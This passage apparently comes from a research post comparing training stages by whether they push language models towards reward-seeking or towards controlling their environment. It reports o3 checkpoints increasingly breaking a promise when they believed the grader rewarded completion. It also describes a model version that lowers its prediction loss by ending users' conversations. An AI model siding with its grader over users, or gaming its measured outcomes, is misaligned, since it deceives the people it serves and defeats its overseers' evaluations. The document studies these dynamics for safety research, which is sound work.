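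They ran this on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that had not yet included safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In coding tests about style, such as which kind of loop to write, the model also sided with the grader over users or developers more often as the run went on. Its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

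Log loss on a fixed file gives an imitator no such reason to consult its beliefs about a grader, because the recorded token is the right answer whatever the grader would prefer. An imitator could still learn to write like a reward-seeking AI if its corpus contained that kind of text. The o3 results don't include a purely pretrained model, since even the early version had been through some reinforcement learning. They show a trend during reward training, but not how far the early version already was from pure imitation.

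The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect when it repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more diverse. A trick for passing one kind of coding test raises reward only on those tests, whereas working out what the grader rewards can raise it on many kinds of task.

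### Retraining on deployment logs

A deployed model's logs contain users' messages, the model's replies, and sometimes ratings. Whether retraining on these logs gives the model an incentive to control its environment depends on which parts the developer uses.

A developer could train the next model to predict the users' messages. The training data is fixed within each round of training, so the first four conditions hold. Between rounds, the users may adapt to the model, and retraining then tends towards performatively stable forecasts, which retraining on the users' responses would leave unchanged.

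Suppose instead that the developer compares two live versions by how well each predicts the users' next messages. For both versions, a reply of "thanks" adds 1 bit of loss and any other reply adds 40. One version gets thanked in 20% of exchanges, so its average loss is 32.2 bits. The other gets thanked in 50%, so its average is 20.5 bits, and the developer keeps it. The second version may have achieved its lower loss by ending conversations, without predicting people any better. Bengio and colleagues forbid this selection on live results for their predictor.

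The developer could also train on the model's own replies. Training on all of them would mostly teach the model to stay as it was. Thinking Machines Lab used fresh samples from a model this way, to preserve its chat skills while it learned the contents of company documents. These samples worked better than samples from a larger model. If the developer keeps only the replies that users rated highly, it is selecting samples by outcome, where the outcome is the user's reaction. If it uses the ratings directly as rewards, the stage becomes reinforcement learning.

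A company that says it uses conversations to improve its models could be doing any of these. To tell which applies to a particular product, an outsider would need to know which parts of the log enter training, whether ratings or later events affect that choice, and how the company picks the version it releases.

### The stages compared

In the table, "within a round" means that a condition holds while one model trains on one file, but can fail if the developer treats successive models as a single policy.

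| Stage | Imitator does not choose its inputs | Demonstrator stays fixed | Outputs do not affect the answers | Learning ignores later effects | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on a fixed corpus | Yes | Yes, within a round | Yes | Yes, unless developers select on results after release | No, but training gives no credit for avoiding errors |
| Fine-tuning on written demonstrations | Yes | Yes, within a round | Yes, if writers don't use the model's drafts | Yes, with the same exception | No, as in pretraining |
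| On-policy distillation, each token scored alone | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but training gives no credit for avoiding errors |
| On-policy distillation, later tokens credited | No | Yes | Yes | No | No, and training rewards avoiding disagreement |
| Fine-tuning on the model's successful samples | Within a round | Within a round | Within a round | No | No, and selection can amplify errors that succeed |
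| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | No | Base policy usually fixed, but the reward is the target | No, if the reward depends on outcomes | No | No, and the agent can exploit the imitator's errors |
| Retraining on deployment logs | Within a round | Within a round | Within a round | Only without selection or reward based on live results | No, and errors can enter the next file |
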